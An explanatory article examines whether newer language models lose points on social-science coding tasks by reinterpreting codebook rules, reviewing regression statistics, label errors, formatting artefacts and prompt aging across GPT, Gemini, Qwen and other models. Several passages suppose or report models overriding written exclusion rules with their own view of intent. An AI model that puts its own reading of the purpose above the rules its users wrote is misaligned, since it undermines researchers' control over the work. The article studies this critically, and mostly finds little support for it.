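# Why newer language models can score worse than older ones on coding tasks with written rules

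## What a fixed coding task is and how a better model can lose points on it

In the social sciences, coding means assigning labels to texts or other items under written rules. For example, a researcher who wants to know how often newspapers blame the government for floods might write down what counts as blame, then have two or more people use those rules to label a few hundred articles. The labels are called codes, and the people are called coders. The codebook is the document that lists the codes, defines each one and gives rules for hard cases. Coding can also mean writing software, which is called "programming" here to avoid confusion.

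Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this work much faster than people. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that human coders needed 144 seconds per text on paragraphs that dispute climate science, while GPT-3.5 needed 4. Researchers who rely on one model must decide whether to switch each time its developer releases a newer one. The newer model sometimes scores lower on the same texts under the same rules, even though it usually solves harder problems in mathematics and programming. One explanation is that, because it reasons better, it works out what the rules ought to mean instead of applying them as written.

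### A codebook with one awkward rule

Suppose researchers want to sort letters to a town council, and write this codebook:

| Code | Definition |
|---|---|
| COMPLAINT | The letter reports a fault in a council service. |
| REQUEST | The letter asks the council for information or action. |

They add an exclusion rule that a letter containing a question must be coded REQUEST, never COMPLAINT, whatever else is in it. They do this because the council must reply to every question it receives, and the study is meant to count the replies it owes. But they leave this reason out of the codebook.

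Suppose a resident writes, "How many more people have to trip over the broken paving outside the library?" Under the exclusion rule, this letter is a REQUEST because it contains a question, though almost anyone would call it a complaint. A clever coder could argue that the question is rhetorical, that whoever wrote the rule had real questions in mind, and that COMPLAINT is therefore the intended code. That is a good argument, but it leads to the wrong label, while a much cruder coder who looks only for a question mark labels the letter correctly.

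The clever coder reinterprets the task, replacing the written rule with their own view of what the task means or is for. Rule adherence means doing what the written rule requires, whether or not the coder would have chosen it.

### From coder to score

Developers first train a language model to continue text. They then apply instruction tuning, which trains the model to respond to a request instead of continuing it. Developers made GPT-3.5 from GPT-3 partly in this way. Instruction tuning allows a researcher to paste a codebook into the prompt and ask for a code. Developers train a reasoning model further to write out intermediate thinking before it answers, and many recent models let the user set how much of this they do or switch it off.

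A version is a particular release of a model, and a newer version is a later release in the same family. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, treats a coder as the combination of a model version, a prompt and the settings that control how the model picks its words, so changing any of the three produces a different coder. A fixed task keeps its items, instructions and scoring the same while the model changes. Haman's benchmark is a fixed task in which he gave 59 models the same 1,000 short posts about academic research, the same five codes and one locked prompt.

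An item's reference label is the answer counted as correct, and human coders usually set it. Haman instead kept a post only when three strong models independently gave it the same code, and then read all 1,000 labels himself. Accuracy is the share of items on which the label from the coder being scored matches the reference label.

Accuracy flatters a coder when one code is very common, since two coders who both use that code most of the time will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

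κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two coders' shares for each code and adding the products. If a model agrees with the reference on 87% of letters and both use each of two codes half the time, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.74. If both instead use REQUEST for 90% of letters, p_e rises to 0.82 and kappa drops to 0.28, although accuracy is still 87%. Some researchers think kappa is too harsh on rare codes. Chew and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. In the second case, AC1 is 0.84. A comparison of model versions therefore has to use the same measure throughout.

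### Three links, and five other ways to lose points

The explanation under test is that the newer version reasons better than the older one, that this leads it to reinterpret the written rule, and that the reinterpretation lowers its score because the reference labels follow the rule.

Any one of the three links can fail even if the other two hold. A new release differs from the last in many ways besides reasoning, so a change in behaviour may have another cause. Better reasoning may also improve compliance, because a more careful model can notice and follow an exclusion rule that an older model overlooked. Reinterpreting the rule loses no points on the many letters where the rule and common sense agree. It can even earn points if the human coders forgot their own exclusion rule and marked the paving letter COMPLAINT.

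The second link needs care, because models were stretching codes well before reasoning models existed. When Chew and colleagues had GPT-3.5 code tweets by Donald Trump, it applied the code for mentions of his immediate family to a tweet about the Secretary of Homeland Security, saying she belonged to his "political family". It did not apply the code for police to a tweet about Florida Highway Patrol troopers, calling them a specific branch of law enforcement. (The researchers warn that a model's stated reasons may not show how it reached its decision.) A single case of a strong model bending a rule therefore proves little, since the chain requires that better reasoning makes such cases more frequent, or at least more harmful.

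There are five competing explanations for a lower score. The newer version may give the right code in a format that the scoring program does not accept. Somebody may have tuned the prompt's wording to suit the previous version. The codebook may be vague, so that the newer version settles an unclear case differently from the human coders without breaking any written rule. The reference labels may be wrong, so that a correct answer loses points. Finally, the drop may be due to chance.

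All of these are plausible. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, had to discard answers that hit the length limit, because a grading program marks a cut-off answer as incorrect regardless of what the model would have written next. A newer version that writes longer explanations would hit such a limit more often. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, cite earlier work in which changing the prompt template moved scores by about five points, which is more than the difference between many pairs of successive versions.

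*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides the best measurement of codebook vagueness. Three people and 13 models coded the same texts twice, the second time with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. A model could hardly have matched the human answer under the first codebook, because the humans did not share one. With the revised rules, several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, while two small older ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse. Their decline is mild evidence against the reinterpretation explanation, because here the weaker models were the ones that had trouble with more detailed written rules.

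### Lost items, gained items and chance

A fall in the total score hides both lost items, which only the older version got right, and gained items, which only the newer version got right. Engineers call these negative and positive flips, terms that *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) already used for updates to image classifiers. A regression occurs when lost items outnumber gained ones, so the newer version scores lower on the fixed task.

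Papers don't all calculate the rate of lost items the same way. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides the number of lost items by the total number of items, while Sheng and Lu divide it by the number the older version got right. If the older version got 800 of 1,000 items right and the newer one got 90 of those wrong, the first method gives 9% and the second gives 11.25%.

A new version can lose points on some problems even when it is clearly better overall. Sheng and Lu compared five pairs of successive open models whose average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points. On one set of 164 programming problems, each newer version failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these losses where the overall gain was smaller, which is also where losses can most easily outnumber gains and lower the total score.

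Whether a balance of losses is more than luck is a question for McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that changed:

McNemar statistic = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this formula to compare each model's results on the same prompts in Chinese and in English, and it works equally well for comparing two versions of a model. If neither version is better, each changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the difference between the number of losses and the number of gains has a standard deviation equal to the square root of their sum. The formula divides the difference by this standard deviation and squares the result, which exceeds 3.84 by chance about one time in twenty.

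Take a fixed task of 1,000 items. With 60 lost and 50 gained, the newer version scores one point lower, and the statistic is 10² / 110 = 0.91. A fair coin produces a gap at least that large about one time in three, so nobody should go looking for a cause. With 90 lost and 50 gained, the score falls four points and the statistic is 40² / 140 = 11.4, which luck would produce less than once in a thousand comparisons. That is a real drop. (When fewer than about 25 items change in all, the approximation is poor and one should calculate the coin-toss odds exactly.)

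Haman's results contain a drop of the second kind. Half of his posts are sarcastic remarks that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had misread. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite coded all 500 of these correctly, while its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, coded 475 correctly. The newer version therefore lost 25 and gained none, which gives a statistic of 25. It did slightly better on the other 500 posts, 486 to 480, and a later preview release coded 498 of the sarcastic posts correctly. This drop shows that regressions on coding tasks happen, but it doesn't support the first link of the chain, because Haman tested only models that answer without extended reasoning, apart from OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

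*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation in scores. A model may answer the same question differently on a second run, and a different sample of equally good questions would have given a different result. Wang calculates that on a set of 164 programming problems, where models get about half right, two separate overall scores must differ by 11 points before the difference is convincing. Comparing the models item by item and averaging over repeated answers reduces that to between 2 and 4 points.

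Repeated runs matter even more when looking for a pattern in the lost items. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked pairs of model versions 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with reasoning switched off, accuracy rose by 2.8 points. 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably deteriorated, although he could not rule out chance for the number that deteriorated. For another pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, he found that a single run would have flagged 329 questions as changed, and a quarter of those were noise. A list of lost items from one run will therefore include some that the newer version would get right on the next try.

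### How wrong reference labels punish the better coder

McNemar's test can rule out chance, but it assumes the reference labels are correct. In the council letters example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 reference labels are wrong because the human coders made mistakes. The older model codes 90% of the other 900 items correctly and repeats the coders' mistake on 60 of the 100 mislabeled ones. The newer model codes 95% of the 900 correctly and repeats the mistake on 10 of the 100.

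| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on 900 sound items | 810 | 855 |
| Matches on 100 wrong labels | 60 | 10 |
| Score out of 1,000 | 870 | 865 |
| Rule applied correctly | 850 | 945 |

There are only two codes, so a model that avoids the wrong one must have chosen the right one. The last row therefore adds 40 correct codes to the older model's 810 and 90 to the newer model's 855, for totals of 850 and 945. The newer model followed the codebook 95 more times but scored five points lower out of 1,000.

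In general, if w is the share of wrong labels, a the accuracy on sound items and r the share of wrong labels that a model repeats, the score is (1 − w)a + wr. The newer model scores lower whenever

w(r_old − r_new) > (1 − w)(a_new − a_old)

which in the example is 0.050 against 0.045. A fall of five items is too small to pass McNemar's test. With 200 wrong labels and the same rates, however, the scores are 840 and 780, and the statistic comes out above 13 however the losses and gains overlap. The test would then certify a regression for a model that had applied the rule correctly 940 times, against 800 for its predecessor.

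All this depends on the older model repeating the coders' mistakes far more often than its general error rate would suggest, 60% against 10%. That happens if both fall for the same surface cue, or if the model learned from labels with the same faults. Philippov and colleagues found a case close to this in word sense disambiguation, where the coder must choose which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. The dictionary's senses play the part of the codes and its definitions that of the codebook. In the sentence "An ancient stone church stands amid the fields", the existing reference label for "fields" was the sense of an open plain; professional lexicographers changed it to enclosed farmland. They reviewed the suspicious items independently, with two votes out of three deciding, and the project changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The researchers then rescored answers that the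 systems had already given, so that only the key changed:

| Reference labels | GPT-5.5 | SANDWiCH |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2017) | 85.4% | 86.6% |
| First correction (2022) | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Second correction (2026) | 95.6% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH, an older, specialised system trained on texts with sense labels, leads by more than a point on the original key but trails by more than ten on the latest. The gains from the change to the latest key should be discounted a little, because the lexicographers saw only items where a panel built from GPT-5.5 disputed the label. But SANDWiCH was already behind under the 2022 key, which predates GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5, released after the panel had finished, also gained 3.3 points from the change to the latest key, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

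These are different kinds of system, though, not two versions of one. Among OpenAI's models in the same study, the newer one scored higher even with the faulty answer key (82.2% for GPT-5-mini against 76.2% for GPT-4o-mini), and correcting the key widened the gap. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image recognition, about half of the best model's errors were on pictures for which no accepted answer was correct. Yet correction changed the order of only about one pair in twenty among the 103 models (a rank correlation of 0.90). Wrong labels routinely lower scores, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that cleaning a benchmark often removed more than half of the models' apparent errors. But wrong labels can reverse the order of two versions only if they also favor the older one.

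One can look for such labels without rechecking every item. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to some 21,000 questions and modelled the chance that a model matches the reference label as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty, a how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, c the floor set by guessing, and d the ceiling, the rate at which an arbitrarily strong model would match. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. They fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better, that is, if stronger models moved away from the reference. Of the flagged items 81% were mislabelled or had no single defensible answer, against 3% of the rest.

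GPT-5.4 decided each item after weighing the judgments of several strong models, so strong models were judging labels that strong models dispute. Many of the faults that Land and Bikel found were what they call "letter-vs.-spirit" faults, in which the reference answer met a surface constraint but the rejected answer better served the intent of the request. Such a label is bad in a test of helpfulness but may be good under a codebook. If stronger models increasingly coded the paving letter as COMPLAINT, their answers would produce the same curve as a labelling error, even though the exclusion rule requires the reference label, REQUEST. A person has to reread the disputed letters against the codebook to tell the two cases apart.

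## Programming tests rerun on later versions, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2

Programming tasks are convenient for finding regressions because they leave less room to argue about reference labels. The written specification serves as the codebook, and researchers check an answer by running the program against a set of tests. They can repeat this whenever a new version comes out. One repetition in 2023 persuaded many people that GPT-4 was getting worse.

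### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's fixed March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave all four the same prompts on eight tasks, with the randomness setting close to zero. For the programming task, they used the 50 newest "easy" problems on LeetCode, a website of short programming exercises. They gave the models each problem with a template to fill in and asked for only the code. They submitted each response unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it, meaning that it was valid Python and passed the tests.

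GPT-4's rate fell from 52% (26 problems) in March to 10% (5 problems) in June, a drop too large to be due to chance. Even if the March version had failed all five problems that the June version solved, 26 losses and 5 gains would give a McNemar statistic of 14.

The cause was formatting. The June version put a line of three backquotes before and after its program, which makes a chat window display the program neatly in a box. LeetCode's judge treats the backquotes as part of the program and rejects it. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code and submitted the programs again, the order of the two GPT-4 versions reversed:

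| Version | Accepted as returned | Accepted with extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 problems, and the March version solved 26. With so few problems, the gain may be due to chance. By an exact binomial test, it is convincing only if the June version failed no more than four problems that the March version had solved. But nothing in these results suggests that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

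The first version of the paper, in July 2023, did not include this rescoring, and many readers accepted the fall in scores as a real decline. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the paper confused capability with behaviour. A model has a capability if some prompt can bring it out, while its behaviour is how it responds to a particular prompt. Most capabilities come from the first stage of training, while developers often adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, so behaviour is likely to change between versions while capability stays about the same. They objected that the paper had not checked whether the code between the backquotes was correct and had penalised the newer version for output meant to be more helpful. The later rescoring supports these objections. In a talk that October, they added that users now needed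 slightly different prompts to get the same capability out of the model.

Their other objection concerned a mathematics task in which the models had to say whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers in the first version of the paper were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 products of two primes, both above 30, and found that the March GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June one called nearly every number composite. In their view, neither was doing the divisions. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and still reported a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1%. Both results can be true because Chen and colleagues drew from all the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of these are even or end in 5, so the March version could get many of them right from the last digit alone.

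The prompt for the prime-number task told the models to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version ignored the instruction, and its answers averaged 4 characters. It therefore reasoned less, at least in writing, whereas the first link of the explanation requires the newer model to reason more.

Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the changes came from a general decline in following instructions, and tested this separately. They asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets about the abstracts of 200 research papers. Compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version had begun to capitalise the answer, though it still used the brackets. They also tested combined instructions. GPT-4 followed simple formatting instructions one at a time about equally well in both months, but when it had to add a comma to each word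 and also remove quotation marks, its success rate dropped by 24 percentage points. This result is more troubling for anyone with a codebook, because codebooks nearly always require a coder to apply several rules at once.

Formatting could also favor the newer version. On a question-answering task run through LangChain, a software package for building applications on language models, GPT-4 matched the expected answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. In at least some cases, the March version had found the right answer but not written it in the form LangChain required.

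The June version added the extra text consistently from one problem to the next, which looks like a habit acquired in fine-tuning rather than a reasoned decision to interpret "the code only" as a request for code that looks good in a chat window. The case is strong evidence that output format can lower scores. It also shows that a newer version can follow written instructions less well, but it does not connect this to better reasoning.

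### GPT-5.2 and nine bioinformatics questions

In a more recent comparison, a much stronger model seems at first to slip on the easiest exercises, as the explanation predicts. Rajesh, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of LLMs on basic bioinformatics tasks requiring multi-step reasoning*, gave several models 104 exercises from Rosalind, a website that teaches the computer analysis of DNA, RNA and proteins. Each exercise has one exact answer, such as a number or a sequence of letters. Every model received the same prompts, and the researchers checked the answers by hand.

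GPT-5.2 answered 80 questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 59. Yet Rajesh and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 did worse on DNA analysis, by 14%, and on restriction mapping, which concerns the places where certain enzymes cut DNA, by 50%. They found smaller drops between two versions of Llama, Meta's family of models. The percentages look very different once one knows how many questions each category contains:

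| Versions compared | Category | Questions | Reported drop | Net loss in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | DNA analysis | 7 | 14% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 | Restriction mapping | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Llama-3 to Llama-4 | Phylogenetics | 14 | 7% | 1 |
| Llama-3 to Llama-4 | Sequence alignment | 14 | about 7% | 1 |

Each drop amounts to one question. A single changed answer is not evidence of anything, since it has to be either a gain or a loss. Pooling the two GPT categories gives two losses and no gains, but two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance. GPT-3.5 had also answered all nine of these questions correctly, so its successor could only match it or do worse. Searching ten categories for those in which the newer version did worse will tend to pick out the ones in which the older version was lucky.

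The researchers tested GPT-4o twice, which incidentally shows how unstable the category scores are. They ran it once through their university's chat service and again through OpenAI's programming interface, which let them control the randomness setting. It scored 49 the first time and 52 the second, and its correct answers on the seven DNA analysis questions rose from four to seven. This three-question difference within one model is larger than the supposed regression in GPT-5.2, which was one question.

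GPT-4o scored 49 against 59 for the older GPT-3.5, a larger fall in the same data that gets less attention. The paper states at one point that GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o, which contradicts its own counts. Even this ten-question gap was not statistically significant under McNemar's test. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 was highly significant, with 36 questions gained and 5 lost.

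This evidence supports only the conclusion that GPT-5.2 is the stronger model. An exercise with one exact answer leaves little to reinterpret, and the answers did not change when the researchers reworded some of the questions. Some of the errors they examined were more mundane. On one exercise, GPT-4o worked out the right amino acids in the right order but garbled the letters when it wrote out the final sequence.

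### A gap of 6.5 points between two tests of GPT-4o

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, asked whether prompt phrasings that help one version still help the next. They repeated part of a 2025 study by Khojah and colleagues, in which models wrote Python functions taken from real software projects. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, Qwen2 with Qwen2.5, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-Large, and ran each prompt three times. They kept 195 tasks after dropping those that had faulty examples or caused trouble in extracting the code.

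Both studies tested GPT-4o, but the rerun's scores averaged 6.5 percentage points lower than the original's, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a regression. Both used the same 195 tasks and the same randomness setting, and both averaged three runs. GPT-4o solved 47.7% of the tasks in the original and 42.3% in the rerun when the prompt contained only the task, 51.6% and 43.6% when it included two worked examples, and 47.2% and 41.0% when it included an instruction to think step by step.

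All three gaps are in the same direction, so the set-up had probably changed. Rudyk and colleagues reached the model through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' models, and they capped the length of answers. The name GPT-4o may also have referred to a different release by then. They do not establish which of these mattered. They suggest that overall pass rates were lower because the rerun used a different Mistral model and left out one particularly successful way of prompting, but neither can explain a gap for GPT-4o under identical prompts.

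Repeating the runs would not have exposed the problem. In the rerun, GPT-4o passed 423, 418 and 416 of 975 attempts, a spread of less than one percentage point, so those three runs alone would have made the measurement look very precise. Averaged over all runs and prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo differed by about a quarter of a point. The gap between two studies of the same model was more than twenty times as large.

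This matters when testers compare a new model's score from their own run with an old model's published score. Suppose a new version solves 5% more of the tasks than GPT-4o does. If testers run it with the rerun's set-up but take GPT-4o's score from the original study, it will appear to score 1.5 points lower than GPT-4o. To compare the two fairly, they have to run both versions themselves, in the same way and at about the same time.

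### How a prompt ages

The comparison between versions inside the rerun is safer, because one team tested them all. These are the average numbers of tasks solved, out of 195, for the two OpenAI models:

| What the prompt contains | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Two worked examples | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| "Think step by step" | 80.7 | 81.0 |
| Right and wrong explanations | 88.3 | 90.3 |
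| Reasoning written as code | 75.7 | 80.0 |

Worked examples were the best prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a team that kept using them after switching to GPT-4o would have seen its score fall from 90 to 85. With any of the other prompts, its score would have risen slightly. The fall is not firmly established. In a single run, a five-task difference fails the coin-toss test even if no task moved in the other direction, since five tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen. But GPT-4o scored lower in all three runs with this prompt, as one would expect if someone had tuned the prompt to the older version.

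Rudyk and colleagues think that newer GPT models have already learned what such prompts used to supply. That may be true of OpenAI's models, but it doesn't hold for all models. Worked examples lowered the older Qwen model's score and slightly raised the newer one's. An instruction to think step by step helped Mistral-7B and hurt Mistral-Large, but Mistral-Large is more than fifteen times the size of Mistral-7B, so this isn't really a comparison between two versions of the same model. None of the six models was a reasoning model, so the study can't show whether reasoning makes prompts lose their benefit sooner.

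OpenAI's advice to programmers, *Using GPT-4.1*, warns that prompts written for other models may not work immediately. The company trained GPT-4.1 to take instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred the user's intent more freely. Three short reminders in the prompt about persistence, using tools and planning raised GPT-4.1's score on a programming benchmark by close to 20%.

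More literal reading can lower a score on a coding task too. In the council letters example, suppose a resident writes, "How are you? The streetlight outside my house has been broken since May." The human coders didn't count the greeting as a question, so they marked the letter COMPLAINT. An older model that infers intent would probably agree with them. A more literal model would apply the exclusion rule because of the question mark and answer REQUEST. It would lose the point because it followed the written rule more exactly than the coders did. This is the opposite of reinterpreting the rule, but the total score would look the same in both cases. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so its literalness doesn't bear on the first link either.

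The advice for GPT-5, which does reason, is closer to the explanation under test. Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025) say in *GPT-5 prompting guide* that vague or contradictory instructions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses up its reasoning trying to reconcile them instead of picking one at random. In their example, a prompt for an assistant that books medical appointments, one rule forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, and a later one tells the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest slot that day without contacting the patient. They fixed the prompt by having the assistant inform the patient first.

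A codebook can have the same flaw. Suppose the council researchers had written that a letter reporting a fault is a COMPLAINT and a letter containing a question is a REQUEST, but did not say which rule takes priority. The letter about the broken paving fits both. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 tends to follow whichever of two conflicting instructions is closer to the end of the prompt, so it would probably answer REQUEST if the question rule came last. GPT-5 might instead reason from the study's purpose and choose COMPLAINT, which would be marked wrong if the reference labels follow the last rule.

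That is a plausible way for reasoning to lead to reinterpretation, so it lends some support to the second link, but only where the codebook is contradictory or unclear. The guide also gives no scores for GPT-5 and an older model on the same faulty prompt. A model that has to choose between two written rules has not overruled either, so the problem is at least as much a bad codebook as too much reasoning.

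OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* treats the difficulty with vague and conflicting instructions as a side effect of following instructions better. It also warns against overly firm language. Cursor, a company that makes an AI-assisted program editor, had a prompt that began "Be THOROUGH when gathering information." Kotha and colleagues describe how this worked well with older models, which needed the encouragement. GPT-5 already tended to gather information, and on small tasks the prompt often made it search repeatedly for information it already had. After Cursor softened the wording, the model chose better when to search. GPT-5 had followed an exaggerated instruction, written to compensate for a weakness in earlier models, rather than replacing it with its own view.

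OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises dropping much of an old prompt, because older prompts often prescribe each step in too much detail, which can make the newer model's answers mechanical. It recommends reserving words such as "always" and "never" for requirements that have no exceptions. Exclusion rules in a codebook are such requirements, so a researcher who shortens a codebook on this advice should keep those rules.

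Sometimes a test cannot be repeated exactly on a newer model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove the temperature setting, which controls randomness, because the newer models do not support it, and to use low reasoning where they previously chose minimal reasoning or none. Someone who used GPT-4.1 to code letters as complaints or requests, at a fixed temperature and without reasoning, therefore cannot reproduce those settings on GPT-6.2. The guide also says that GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger of the two GPT-6.2 models, may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. That is sensible in a conversation, but a scoring program that accepts only COMPLAINT or REQUEST will mark such a reply wrong.

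Against all this stand OpenAI's own measurements, which show GPT-5 following instructions better than the models before it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) compares it with GPT-4.1 and with o3, an earlier reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE (writing text under set constraints) | 65.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| MultiChallenge (using details from earlier in a conversation) | 46.2% | 60.4% | 69.6% |
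| OpenAI's internal test (hard instructions based on developers' feedback) | 49.1% | 47.4% | 64.0% |

Only the last row shows anything like the predicted pattern. On a set of competition mathematics problems, o3 scored 88.9% against 46.4% for GPT-4.1, but it scored slightly lower on the internal test. That difference is under two points, and OpenAI does not give the number of items, so it may well be chance. GPT-5, which also reasons before it answers, beat both by about 15 points or more on that test. These results count against the general claim that models follow instructions less well as they reason better. They leave open the narrower possibility that a model overrules a rule that looks mistaken, as the exclusion rule does for the paving letter, because a constraint on the form of a text, such as those in COLLIE, is unlikely to look mistaken.

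## Successive models coding text from one codebook

Codebook definitions can easily look mistaken, because researchers give everyday words narrow meanings that suit their study. If stronger reasoning makes a model more likely to substitute its own sense of a word, better models should agree less with human coders when the codebook stays the same.

### Chat messages from five group tasks

In *Automated Coding of Communications in Collaborative Problem-solving Tasks Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) at ETS, an American testing organisation, compared four OpenAI models at coding text chats in which small teams had worked on a problem together. Two trained people coded every message. Each model then received the same prompt, with a definition and about ten examples of each code, and coded about 1,500 messages from each of five tasks. The researchers calculated kappa between each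 model and the more expert of the two people.

They used two codebooks. The one for the two science tasks, on condensation and volcanic eruptions, has four codes: sharing ideas, negotiating ideas, regulating problem solving, and maintaining communication. The other is for three tasks in which teams planned a fundraising event, chose an apartment, or worked out which number each letter stood for. Its five codes include asking for information, giving it, and acknowledging what a partner has said.

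| Task | Second human coder | GPT-4 (April 2024) | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1-mini (Sept. 2024) | o3-mini (Jan. 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensation | 0.779 | 0.525 | 0.576 | 0.457 | 0.493 |
| Volcano | 0.685 | 0.554 | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.569 |
| Fundraising event | 0.527 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.561 | 0.574 |
| Letters and numbers | 0.739 | 0.735 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.733 |
| Apartment | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.694 | 0.687 | 0.729 |

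The two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, did not improve on GPT-4o overall. The average kappa over the five tasks was 0.62 for GPT-4, 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.59 for o1-mini and 0.62 for o3-mini.

Many of the gaps are too small to mean much. If the 1,500 messages in a task were independent, two such kappas would rarely differ by more than about 0.05 by chance. But the messages come from perhaps 15 to 30 conversations per task, so they are not independent and the true margin is wider. The 0.083 drop from GPT-4o to o3-mini on condensation is probably real, but the drops on the volcano and fundraising tasks, both under 0.04, may be due to chance.

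On why the reasoning models did no better, Hao and colleagues say only that extra reasoning may not help with this particular task. Size is another possible cause. The "mini" models are small, cheap versions, so comparing them with GPT-4o changes both model size and reasoning. The fairest comparison of successive versions here is between o1-mini and o3-mini, and o3-mini scored higher on all five tasks. However, GPT-4o scored 0.039 below GPT-4 on the apartment task, although neither is a reasoning model.

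With the codebook used for the science tasks, o3-mini trailed GPT-4o by an average of 0.06, while with the codebook used for the other three tasks, the two models were level on average. The science tasks were also the ones where all four models fell well short of the agreement between the two people. Hao and colleagues first suspected the scientific vocabulary, but on condensation messages without any scientific terms, GPT-4o still reached only 0.573, against 0.784 for the second person. They concluded that the science codebook was the more likely cause, because its developers had worked mainly from theory, while the other codebook also drew on real chats. However, they never applied both codebooks to the same chats, so the difference may have come from the tasks themselves.

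One sample transcript suggests how a careful reader could lose points under the science codebook, which counts agreement as negotiating ideas. In the transcript, one participant writes that molecules are always moving and the partner replies "Yeah". The human code for this reply is "maintaining communication", which the codebook reserves for social talk unrelated to the content. A model that applied the codebook's definitions would answer "negotiating" and be marked wrong. The prompt for the other three tasks includes a cruder cue, that requests for information usually end with a question mark, which leaves less to reason about.

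This could explain why o3-mini fell behind only on some tasks, but it is a guess, because the study examined GPT-4o's errors and not those of the reasoning models. If correct, it would also suggest that the fault lies in an unclear definition or a doubtful reference label, because a model that counts "Yeah" as agreement has not replaced any written rule. GPT-4o's errors were also hard to fix. When Hao and colleagues added examples of its most common mistakes to the prompt, its kappa on the volcano task rose only from 0.604 to 0.637. On the condensation task, the targeted mistakes became rarer, but other mistakes replaced them.

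### Agreement with people across model generations

Across a longer series of models, agreement with human coders has risen or held steady. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* covers 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026. The models coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, answering yes or no to questions such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. Three doctoral students coded the same texts without joint training. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for more than two coders.

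On the seven tasks where the students agreed best, their average alpha with each other was 0.61. The twelve models other than the oldest, Mistral 7B, each averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged only 0.28 with each other, and the same twelve models averaged 0.29 to 0.44. The recent medium-sized and large models performed about equally well, with no sign that the newest ones agreed less with the human coders.

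GPT-5.5 drafted the codebooks for these tasks from the published articles, and the researchers corrected them. This could have favoured GPT-5.5 or its relatives, but the researchers also repeated the exercise with three detailed codebooks from earlier studies. One of these sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 codes, each with a definition, exclusion rules and examples. Agreement with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an average of 0.46 for the three students. Strong models should have done badly on this codebook if they tended to override exclusion rules.

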